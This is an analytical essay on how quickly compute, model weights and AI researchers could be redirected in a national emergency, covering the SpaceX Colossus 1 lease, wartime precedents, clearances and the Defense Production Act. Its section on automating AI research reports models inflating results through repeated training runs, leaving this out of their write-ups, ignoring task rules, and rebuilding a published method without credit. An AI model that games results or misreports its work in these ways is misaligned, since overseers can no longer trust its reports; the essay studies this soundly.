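The best test so far of moving a whole data center from one AI company to another began in early May 2026. Anthropic was badly short of compute. It had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to remarks by Amodei reported in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had compute to spare. It had acquired Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and with it Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that xAI had built to train its Grok models. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use the entire site, with over 220,000 Nvidia accelerators and more than 300 megawatts of power, "within the month."

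Colossus 1 was built unusually fast, partly because xAI put it in a former Electrolux building. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024. The site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s by September 2, and about 200,000 chips the following February. Even this record-setting project took four months to reach its first large block of capacity and ten to approach full size. Anthropic's deal with Google and Broadcom, listed in the same announcement, would start to supply new capacity only in 2027.

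Public evidence shows only roughly when Anthropic took over the Memphis chips. Anthropic raised its customers' usage limits on the day of the announcement, but it also credited other recent compute deals, so the increase doesn't show that it already had the chips. According to the prospectus SpaceX filed on May 20 for its share sale, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity ramped up. Those terms also covered part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site, so the June increase in capacity may have been there. Epoch AI's entry for Colossus 1, with satellite images up to mid-June, lists the site as operational and Anthropic as its user.

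Computing leases helped lift SpaceX's AI revenue to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). One unnamed customer accounted for $5.0 billion of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Three months at the price agreed in May would have come to $3.75 billion, so by then Anthropic was probably paying for all of the original capacity and some it had added since. The full handover of Colossus 1 most likely happened between late May and the end of June, roughly three to eight weeks after the announcement.

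### Why the site suited inference

Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May that the company wanted Colossus 1 for inference, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives a technical reason why the site suited inference better than training. Drawing on a report from the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, it puts the site's chips at roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. xAI had installed whatever it could get. When one training job runs on all of these chips, the faster ones finish each step early and wait for the slower ones. Inference avoids this because each group of identical chips can answer its own requests at its own speed. The site's chips reportedly did only 11 percent of the useful work they could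 in theory do, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google.

The waiting can explain only a small part of that gap. Epoch AI rates the whole site at 276,000 H100 equivalents. If all 220,000 chips slowed to the pace of an H100, the site would still have about 80 percent of its capacity. That would lower a normal 40 percent to 32 percent, nearly three times the reported figure. Mixed hardware also causes networking and software problems, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

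The article's headline claim that the design made Colossus 1 unusable for training Grok is too strong. According to Epoch AI, the site reportedly ran jobs on more than 150,000 chips in February 2025. An operator can also run a training job on only one type of chip and use the rest for other work.

A simpler explanation is that SpaceX didn't need the site. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Grok's user base had never grown large enough to need it. Musk wrote that training had already moved to Colossus 2 before he agreed to the lease, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Axios cautions that the 11 percent could reflect weak demand, inefficient use of the chips, or both. Colossus 1's mixed chips probably made it the obvious site to give up once SpaceX had a newer one with uniform hardware.

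### The notice period

Reports differ on how soon either side could end the lease. SpaceX's first filing allowed either party to leave on 90 days' notice, with payments totaling nearly $45 billion over three years if the deal ran its course, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A week later, Musk called it a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that and said SpaceX had asked for the short term, The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported. SpaceX then amended the filing to allow notice only after the first three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

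Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk and the amended filing may have been describing the same minimum. Taken literally, his version would have guaranteed Anthropic nine months. The terms in Anthropic's October prospectus are even longer. Cape Fear Advisors reads them as allowing notice from January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits would be in April and May. The companies had signed more deals between May and October, which may explain the change.

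Musk said he wanted a short lease because SpaceX might need the compute back. Under any of these versions, SpaceX would have to wait at least three months for chips that its engineers could put on new work within a day or so. The same clause would delay a government borrowing the chips, unless the law let it override the contract.

Nearly all the conditions favored this transfer. The site had spare capacity, Anthropic already used hardware from the same chipmaker, and the new work was inference. Both companies wanted the deal, and Musk had met Anthropic's senior leaders only the week before the announcement. A government would probably need longer to take over a busy cluster for training against its owner's wishes.

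### The computing consortium of 2020

Colossus 1 was a private deal. The closest precedent for a transfer organized by a government is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. The White House science office, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and IBM put it together in about a week and announced it on March 22, 2020. National laboratories, universities, NASA and the large cloud companies offered time on their machines. Researchers sent in short proposals, a panel judged them on merit, and the consortium matched the successful ones with a suitable computer. The members began with about 330 petaflops (330 million billion operations a second) and later offered around 600. They supported more than 100 projects, many of them searches for molecules that might block the virus.

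That was far quicker than the ventilator line at Kokomo, but the consortium asked much less of its members, who were volunteers and never had to give up a whole machine. Many of the computers already served outside scientists, so user accounts, support staff and working scientific software were in place. The consortium only had to add a way of choosing which projects got computing time. In most of the medical projects, a promising molecule still had to go through months of laboratory tests after the computing was done.

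In October 2021 a White House committee published a blueprint for a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve, in which owners of computers would agree in advance to make them available in a crisis. Such agreements would also help redirect AI clusters, but someone would still have to decide which customers or experiments should lose their chips.

### What the chips are already doing

Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it made public on October 26, 2026, calls the company's compute "a single, fungible pool" and describes moving it among research, model development, customers and internal use. It also warns investors that if the company's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them. Gan uses the first statement to support the assumption that research chips could serve customers after takeoff, and the warning to support the opposite assumption.

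The two statements can be reconciled because they concern different timescales. Anthropic's software lets it shift work among the chips it has from one day to the next, but its contracts run for one to 20 years, and over that time a company could easily find that it had committed to the wrong chips in the wrong places. A government request for something very different from what the company had planned could produce the same mismatch overnight. For example, a fleet bought to serve chatbot users might be poorly suited to a single enormous training run.

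Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Gan puts paying customers' share of that compute at no more than 27 percent, compared with no more than 38 percent in 2025. The 27 percent estimate may already be out of date. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, including $5.0 billion for compute on short-term contracts. If most of that short-term compute was SpaceX capacity and Anthropic used it for inference, customers may have received at least half of the total.

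OpenAI's split of compute spending has shifted in a similar direction. Gan cites estimates that research and development fell from about three quarters of the company's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. According to the analysis Gan uses for 2024, by Josh You of Epoch AI, most of that year's research compute went to experiments and only a minority to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

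Some of these uses are easier to interrupt than others. Experiments are mostly small jobs, and a company can stop thousands of them in an hour and restart the useful ones later. A final training run occupies a large part of a cluster for weeks or months, but it saves checkpoints, so stopping it wastes little finished work. Service to customers is harder to interrupt, because a hospital or bank may have built its own software around the model and can't pause and resume the way a training run can.

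### Sorting one company's fleet

A hypothetical company has a million accelerators, and the government wants them for a new safety project that will train many research models. The data is not classified, and the project's code already runs on the company's main type of chip.

| Current use | Chips | Time to start the new work | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research experiments on the main chip type | 400,000 | Hours | Stop the jobs and load the new ones |
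| One large training run, same chip type | 150,000 | Hours | Save a checkpoint first |
| Customers, at large uniform sites | 200,000 | Weeks | Customers need time to move or accept slower service |
| Customers, at a leased site with mixed chips | 100,000 | Weeks | As above, and engineers must group the chips by type and test the network |
| Research on another maker's chips | 150,000 | Months | Engineers must rewrite and test the training code |

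In this fleet, 55 percent of the chips could move in hours, another 30 percent in weeks and the last 15 percent in months. To provide that 55 percent, the company would have to stop all its research on the main chip type, which is an extreme request. A smaller request would be easy to meet. Five percent of the fleet is 50,000 chips, which the company could take entirely from experiments on the first day.

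The timetable depends more on the task than on the fleet. If the government only wanted to run the company's existing model, and that model already ran on both makers' chips, almost all of the million chips could switch within a day or two. The weeks the table lists for customers would then depend on how much disruption to allow. If the work were classified, only the few chips at already approved sites could start within hours. The rest might take as long as Microsoft's supercomputer in Iowa did.

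The same company could also be much less ready than the table suggests. The times apply only if someone has already prepared the project's code, chosen the experiments and put the data in the right place. If that work takes a month, 550,000 chips would be idle until it is done.

### Copying the weights

A company that lent its chips would have to do without them, but it could hand over an exact copy of its model and keep using the original. Factories could not be copied this way. Even with Grumman's help, General Motors needed eight months to build its first Grumman fighter.

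The copying itself is very quick. For a file of $S$ bytes and a link that carries $B$ bits a second, the minimum time is

$$t = \frac{8S}{B} = \frac{8 \times 2 \times 10^{12}}{10^{11}} = 160 \text{ seconds}$$

for two terabytes over a 100-gigabit link. Real transfers run somewhat below a link's full speed, and the receiving site then has to spread the file among its servers, but all of this fits within an hour or so.

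Running the copy requires chips and software as well as the file. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 25 of them, and in practice the model would need four servers with eight chips each. A site with 100,000 H100s could run about 3,000 such copies at once. The site would also need the software that splits the model among the chips and queues requests, and the instructions and filters that the company normally uses with its model. Without those filters, the model might behave quite differently from the one an agency had tested. If the company supplies all of this and the chips are a familiar type, the copy could be answering questions within a day or so.

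Improving the model would take much more work. To continue training where the company left off, the new owner would want the full checkpoint, which with common training methods is six to eight times the size of the weights. The same link could transfer even that in about 20 minutes. It would be harder to hand over the training code, the data, the practice problems with their automatic graders, and the records of failed attempts and why they failed. A team without these could still adapt the model to a narrow task, but to build a better general model, it would have to reconstruct much of the company's research program or bring in people who had worked on it.

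### Security and the speed of a transfer

Companies have good reasons to make copying model weights slow. Unlike someone who steals a tank, a thief with the weights can make as many copies as he likes, and nobody can take them back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the policy research organization RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to steal or misuse weights and advises companies to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. An emergency transfer goes against this advice by adding a copy on a system that the company does not control.

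Some defenses against the theft of model weights work by limiting transfer speed. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to restrict how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and that access to the weights required approval from two people. It did not publish the limit, but at a hypothetical 100 megabits a second, two terabytes would take about 44 hours to leave, and at 10 megabits a second, more than 18 days. The limit gives security staff time to notice a theft, but it delays an authorized transfer just as much unless someone lifts it. A company would be right to make the limit difficult to lift, since an intruder might well pose as an official with an urgent order.

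The receiving site then has to be as secure as the one the weights came from, or a thief will target it instead. Nvidia's accelerators from the H100 onward can help by keeping a model encrypted outside the chip's protected memory while it runs, so that the people who operate the servers cannot easily read it. Guards, separate networks and background checks still take as long to arrange as they do for any other secure site. If the site has not already been prepared, a copy that takes three minutes could be delayed for months.

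A government could avoid most of that wait by having the company store an encrypted copy at an approved site before any crisis and keep the key elsewhere. In an emergency the company would only have to release the key. But someone must guard the extra copy for years, even though it may never be needed, and replace it every time the company trains a better model.

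## Moving the researchers

Model weights can reach a new site within minutes, but few people know how to improve the model. Aircraft makers had a similar shortage of skilled workers in 1940, and they overcame much of it by changing the work so that it required less skill.

### Dividing skilled work

Before the war, highly skilled mechanics assembled each airplane from the floor up, adjusting the parts as they went. By 1944 the big plants had moving lines, where each worker repeated a few operations with specialized tools. *The Production Record* concludes that companies could probably never have trained enough people in time to do a 1939 mechanic's whole job. Training them to do a small part of it was much easier. Employment in the industry, including subcontractors, rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Output per worker also rose, from 1.05 pounds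 of airframe per working day in July 1941 to 2.70 pounds in July 1944, even though the average recruit was less skilled.

The method had limits, because the more unskilled people a plant hired, the more it depended on the few who could supervise them. Army Air Forces officials persuaded the draft authorities to defer large numbers of technicians, and in 1943 they released some men from active service to work in an aircraft engine plant for up to a year. Engineers were so scarce that some quit established firms and made huge profits by setting up their own.

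AI companies already divide some of their research among separate teams, which gather data, write training code, keep the clusters running and test the finished models. Outside contractors can write practice problems without knowing how the training works. Choosing the next experiment is harder to divide, as is deciding whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug. Engineers could split up the assembly of a B-24 because they already knew the steps, but nobody yet knows the steps for making a new kind of model safe.

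Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, divided part of its work. One design used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, and predicting the result took a great deal of arithmetic. A group of women, most of them married to the laboratory's scientists, did the calculations on mechanical calculators, with one adding, another multiplying and another cubing. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, compares this to an assembly line. But the physicists working on the theory had struggled with the behavior of fluids until Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert in the subject, came to help.

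### Tacit knowledge

MacKenzie wrote that study with Graham Spinardi to find out how much bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. In their definitions, quoted in Physics Today, explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send to strangers. Tacit knowledge is what people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Someone who lacks it has to work alongside people who have it, or rediscover it by trial and error.

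In interviews, American weapons designers said they used programs of up to a million lines, yet considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual energy of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. Experienced designers had a feel for when to distrust the program. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. A new designer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer counted only about 50 good ones in the United States in the late 1980s, and another estimated about 70.

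The history of the first atomic bombs also supports this. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the whole laboratory had room for 43. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the plutonium bomb there, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it, but Soviet scientists still had to do the same calculations and experiments. They took four years from receiving the documents to test a bomb, slightly longer than the original project took.

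This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Soviet engineers also had to build an entire atomic industry in those four years, which they would have needed to do even with complete documents. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain still took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to develop and test its own bomb. The American designers had a reason to stress the importance of unwritten knowledge, since many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. And the first test in every later country seems to have worked. By contrast, the first two tests by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, fizzled in 1953, even though its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written. They failed partly because Livermore's designers had chosen to try a new kind of core.

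AI research probably depends less on unwritten knowledge than nuclear weapons work did. Training code gives a computer complete instructions, whereas warhead specifications left out details as small as how a worker clamped a part, which could affect how well two metals bonded. AI researchers can also relearn lost tricks more easily, because a small training experiment takes hours, while a nuclear test was expensive and destroyed any instruments close to the bomb.

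Rivals catch up quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, behind only two other models. In cybersecurity, the best model whose weights anyone can download scored about the same as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. If the craft took ten years to learn, these gaps would be much wider.

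Firms that catch up with the leader already have experienced teams, including some people who used to work for it. A team that a government built from scratch would be slower. Much of the knowledge of which failed experiments are worth retrying, or which unusual numbers mean a training run is going wrong, is still in people's heads. A government would therefore lose the least time by giving an existing team a new goal and leaving it in place with its own tools. That team might start within days. A new laboratory whose staff had never worked together would probably need months to work as well, but not the five years that a bomb designer needs.

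### How many people, and from where

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, a year after it released ChatGPT, and many of them were not researchers. It is now several times larger, though its headcount includes sales and support staff. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models lists more than 500 contributors. Probably a few thousand people at the leading American companies work directly on frontier models. Five thousand would be about a quarter of one percent of the aircraft workforce of 1943.

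Because so few people are involved, a chief executive could reassign the right researchers in an afternoon, and nobody would have to recruit and train a million beginners. Replacing any who are unavailable would be harder, because there is no reserve of unemployed experts. If a project needs 20 specialists in detecting deception by AI models and eight decline, it may have to wait while others learn the subject.

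Many of these researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, 37 percent in the United States, and the rest elsewhere. The figures include university researchers, and a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality because many immigrants later become citizens. But even if half of those with foreign degrees had become citizens, nearly a third of the total would still be foreign nationals.

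This need not delay unclassified work, but it can exclude people from classified work altogether. Normally only US citizens can hold a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information. A foreign national with a rare skill can sometimes get limited access, though not to top-secret material. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship.

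Citizens also have to wait. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported in September 2026 that a first Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee took 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 for the background investigation and 126 for the final decision. A Secret clearance took 197 days. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* (2026) gives shorter government-wide averages of 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret, but these leave out the slowest tenth of cases. A researcher with family and bank accounts in another country could easily be in that tenth.

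About 80 percent of workers going through vetting can start on a preliminary decision while the full investigation continues, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026). Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate, and it includes jobs that don't involve classified information.

| Researcher's position | Likely wait before classified work |
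|---|---|
| Already cleared at the right level, moving within the Department of War | About 2 days |
| US citizen, starting on a preliminary decision | About 45 days for most high-risk posts, if agencies meet their target for 2028 |
| US citizen, full Top Secret clearance | About 8 months |
| Foreign national | Years, or never |

An order from the president could shorten some of these waits. The main investigating agency had more than 152,000 cases pending in mid-2026, so 2,000 AI researchers would add little more than one percent to its workload. Officials could also put them at the front of the queue. Investigators would still have to interview people and check records, and the agency's investigations for high-risk posts took 60 days on average, even excluding the slowest cases.

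The simplest way to save this time is to keep most of the work unclassified. A company's private research isn't a state secret unless the government makes it one, and neither a pause in training nor a large program of safety research would require most staff to see classified material. This would weaken protection against spies, though clearances don't remove that risk either. The British mission to Los Alamos included both Taylor, who helped the Americans understand implosion, and Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

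### Refusal and resignation

War plants constantly lost workers. In 1942 aircraft manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to increase their workforce by 1,000. They could tolerate this turnover because most recruits could soon do the jobs of the workers who had left. An AI project that lost researchers at the same rate would be in serious trouble.

No current US law lets the government draft researchers into a laboratory. The government's general power to conscript people into the armed forces lapsed in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. Even then, conscription would probably work badly for research. A commander can see whether a soldier has dug a trench, but would find it hard to tell whether a reluctant researcher was deliberately doing poor work.

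In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they had. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By Monday, employees were circulating a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned. About 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The final count that day was 747 out of 770 employees, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within days.

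The threat was credible because the staff would have given up little by leaving. According to the letter, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, Microsoft had positions for everyone, so they could have kept their colleagues and carried on with much the same research. They also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employee shares depended on the company surviving in good shape. A government that tried to replace a popular leader, or to move a team against its will, might meet the same resistance. But the episode is weak evidence of how many people would give up their careers over a principle.

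The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was a better test of that. Employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urging their companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. By March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of rival companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI had lost at least one employee over the controversy, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work.

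Google then made its own deal with the Pentagon. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that by May, organized protest from staff had consisted mainly of another open letter, with around 1,000 signatures. In 2018, thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse. Google has since closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes organizing harder. The signatories of the new letter are a small fraction of Google's well over 100,000 employees, though they could include a large part of a particular research team.

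So far, objections to military work have produced many signatures and few known resignations. The signers objected to particular uses rather than to all work for the government. Researchers would probably be much more willing to find security holes in hospital software, or to study how to keep advanced AI under control. They are most likely to refuse orders to help with surveillance or weapons, and officials should expect delays from such refusals even if the company's management agrees.

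### Changing employers for money

Researchers move quickly when a job offer is good enough. Microsoft promised jobs to OpenAI's entire staff over one weekend. In the spring of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting for a new laboratory, reportedly offering some people packages worth more than $100 million. On June 30 he announced 11 prominent recruits, most of them from OpenAI and Google. This was closer to wartime engineers leaving aircraft firms to get rich than to anything a government organized.

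Money was less effective at keeping researchers than at recruiting them. At least two who joined Meta's laboratory that summer returned to OpenAI within about a month. Researchers' freedom to leave would also threaten a government project. Many of the largest AI companies are in California, where courts generally don't enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A company that lent its best people to dull but urgent work might lose them to a rival.

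The government could not outbid AI companies for researchers with ordinary salaries, because the main federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year. It could instead pay the companies for the work and leave the researchers on their payrolls. It got bombers from Ford this way, without having to hire Ford's engineers. This arrangement would also keep teams together and let staff keep the shares that often make up most of their pay.

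### Can AI do the researchers' work?

A government that cannot get enough experts might hope to use AI systems in their place. AI systems already write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Claude writes 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code.

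Kwa (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when writing code becomes eight times faster. Coding is only part of the job, and the rest takes as long as before. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, he found that total output more than doubled in every standard economic model he tried. Colleagues at METR, the AI testing organization where he works, disagree with some of his assumptions.

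AI also does more than write code. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug training systems and run experiments, and that the model post-trained a smaller one, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. In post-training, developers refine a model's skills and behavior after pretraining. In one Anthropic experiment described by The Next Web, AI agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week.

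Inventing a method is harder. In October 2026 Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, described a test by Epoch AI that asked models to do a whole research project. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing post-training method and 3,000 hours of accelerator time each, with no access to the internet. Their task was to invent something better. The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes, and which neither model had seen. Epoch compared their improvements with SDPO's:

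$$\text{share of the human gain} = \frac{\text{score of the AI's method} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{score of SDPO} - \text{baseline score}}$$

Sol reached 15 percent, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's share was 35 percent on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared results after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules of the task. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

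Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. Their own reasoning identified this as misleading. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An expert had to check everything, which used up some of the time the models were supposed to save experts.

Newer models did better, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which made the test easier. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the original result. This may be a small example of tacit knowledge in AI research, because the written method was not enough to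 reproduce the gain. It may equally be a weakness of the models that a good human engineer would not share.

The test is also limited because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded. Most human researchers with 3,000 hours of accelerator time would not have invented anything as good, and a fairer comparison would include the many human projects that failed. Still, other tests found a similar weakness. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents took on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors, who graded the results, rejected both. AI as Normal Technology, a site run by two of the researchers involved, adds that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, had agents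 improve a small training run without internet access. Claude Fable 5 was among the models that did far better than the rest, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

The latest models have not closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

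Progress at the companies has nonetheless sped up. In an assessment of Anthropic from the same month, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase. Models can apparently save researchers a great deal of time even if they rarely invent methods themselves.

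AI agents are somewhat like the unskilled recruits who worked in aircraft production. They are plentiful, can start at once, and need supervisors who understand the whole job. But a company with spare chips can add thousands of agents in a day, which is a large advantage over recruits. If each researcher now does twice as much work as in 2024, a safety project could lose half its staff and still do as much as the full team would have done then. It would have to keep the people who can tell a real result from a lucky one, who are the hardest to replace.

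## Ownership, contracts and legal powers

Ford, General Motors and Chrysler remained private companies from 1940 to 1945, so private ownership alone doesn't distinguish today's AI companies from wartime manufacturers. But some of the methods the government used to get private owners to cooperate in the 1940s would work much less well on an AI company.

### What moved the owners of war plants

The US government began by offering companies financial incentives. A factory for bomber engines would be worth little once the war ended, so few companies wanted to pay for one. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary in August 1940 that a capitalist country preparing for war has to let business make money out of it, or business won't work. That October, Congress let companies deduct the cost of new defense plants from their taxable income over five years. The armed services also signed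 many contracts that covered a company's costs plus a fixed fee, so a carmaker risked little by misjudging the cost of a product it had never made.

The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency founded in August 1940, paid for whole factories and leased them to the companies that ran them. It leased Willow Run to Ford, for example. The agency put billions of dollars into about 2,300 projects, and by the end of the war it owned roughly nine tenths of the country's magnesium capacity and more than half of its aluminum capacity. The government paid for about two thirds of all new manufacturing plant during the war.

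Legal orders moved carmakers into war work when money could not. Carmakers kept building cars through 1941 because cars were selling well. The 1942 ban on car production left war work as the only large business open to them, and because it applied to every carmaker at once, none had to fear losing customers to a rival.

The government controlled materials as well as products. At first it gave defense orders priority ratings, and suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first. Military buyers issued so many top ratings that a rating soon guaranteed very little. In 1943 the War Production Board moved to allocation, dividing the expected supply of steel, copper and aluminum among the agencies, which divided their shares among contractors. Current US law still allows both priority ratings and allocation.

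Seizure was the last resort, and it worked better for getting people back to work than for fixing a badly run company. A law of September 1940 let the president take over a plant whose owner refused a defense order, though Roosevelt mostly seized plants to end strikes. On June 9, 1941, for example, soldiers took control of North American Aviation's factory at Inglewood, California. Work resumed within days under the same managers, and the Army left in early July. In April 1942, the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical because of its poor management and put new people in charge. The company still performed poorly, and the Navy canceled its last aircraft contract in 1944.

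### Idle factories and busy chips

Many factories had spare capacity in 1940, after ten years of depression, so their owners had reason to welcome a government order. AI companies are more like the carmakers in 1941. Anthropic has usually been short of compute, so any chip it lends to the government could have earned money or helped develop its next model.

For a modest transfer, the government could simply pay. Suppose it wants 50,000 accelerators for a year. At an assumed rent of \$3 an hour for each chip, the cost is

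$$50{,}000 \times 8{,}760 \times \$3 \approx \$1.3 \text{ billion}$$

That is a small sum for the Pentagon. It would not cover the harm to a company that fell behind its rivals while it was without its chips, which is probably the company's main worry. Requiring the same share from every American company would ease that worry, as the order ending car production did for carmakers, but companies could still fall behind foreign competitors.

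The government has lost much of its power to attract companies by paying for new facilities. Aircraft companies in 1940 couldn't expand on the necessary scale without public money, but AI companies are already expanding without it. The nearest modern equivalent to the Defense Plant Corporation is Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA), under which the government can offer loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments. Congress has appropriated at least \$13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Anthropic alone spent about three quarters of that amount on compute and infrastructure in three months of 2026.

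### The Defense Production Act today

The DPA is in force, but most of its powers are due to expire on December 11, 2026. The US Congress extended them from September 30 in a stopgap budget law, which the president signed on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A House bill would renew the powers until September 2031 and narrow Title I, which lets the president give orders to companies. At present he can use Title I whenever he "deems" it necessary for national defense, subject to some findings about scarcity. Under the bill he would also need a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

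Congress has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense: from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The first lapse included the whole Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush kept the priority system running in January 1991 by relying on other laws, including a section of the draft law that still lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant if the company refuses. That section covers "articles or materials," so it applies more clearly to goods such as trucks than to computing services.

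Four sections of the DPA never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One protects companies from claims for damages when they break a contract to obey an order under the Act. Another allows competitors to cooperate under a government-approved agreement and gives them a defense against antitrust charges.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains why the difference between Title I's two powers matters. The first lets an agency mark its order as rated, which requires the supplier to fill it before any unrated orders. The company normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order, and much less in an emergency. If it accepts, it passes the rating on to its own suppliers. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, so courts and companies know this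 power well.

The second power lets the president require a company to accept a contract and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Presidents have used allocation very little since the Korean War, when the government used it to divide metals between military and civilian users. The main dispute is whether the government can make a company supply something it doesn't normally make. Some agencies believe it can, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge cited by Rozenshtein, argues that Congress should have said so clearly and didn't. The regulations also let a company reject a rated order for an item or service it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

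Courts have lately become less willing to find sweeping powers in vague laws, but Congress plainly wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct industry. Willfully refusing to comply is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison or a \$10,000 fine. The fine would be trivial for a large AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

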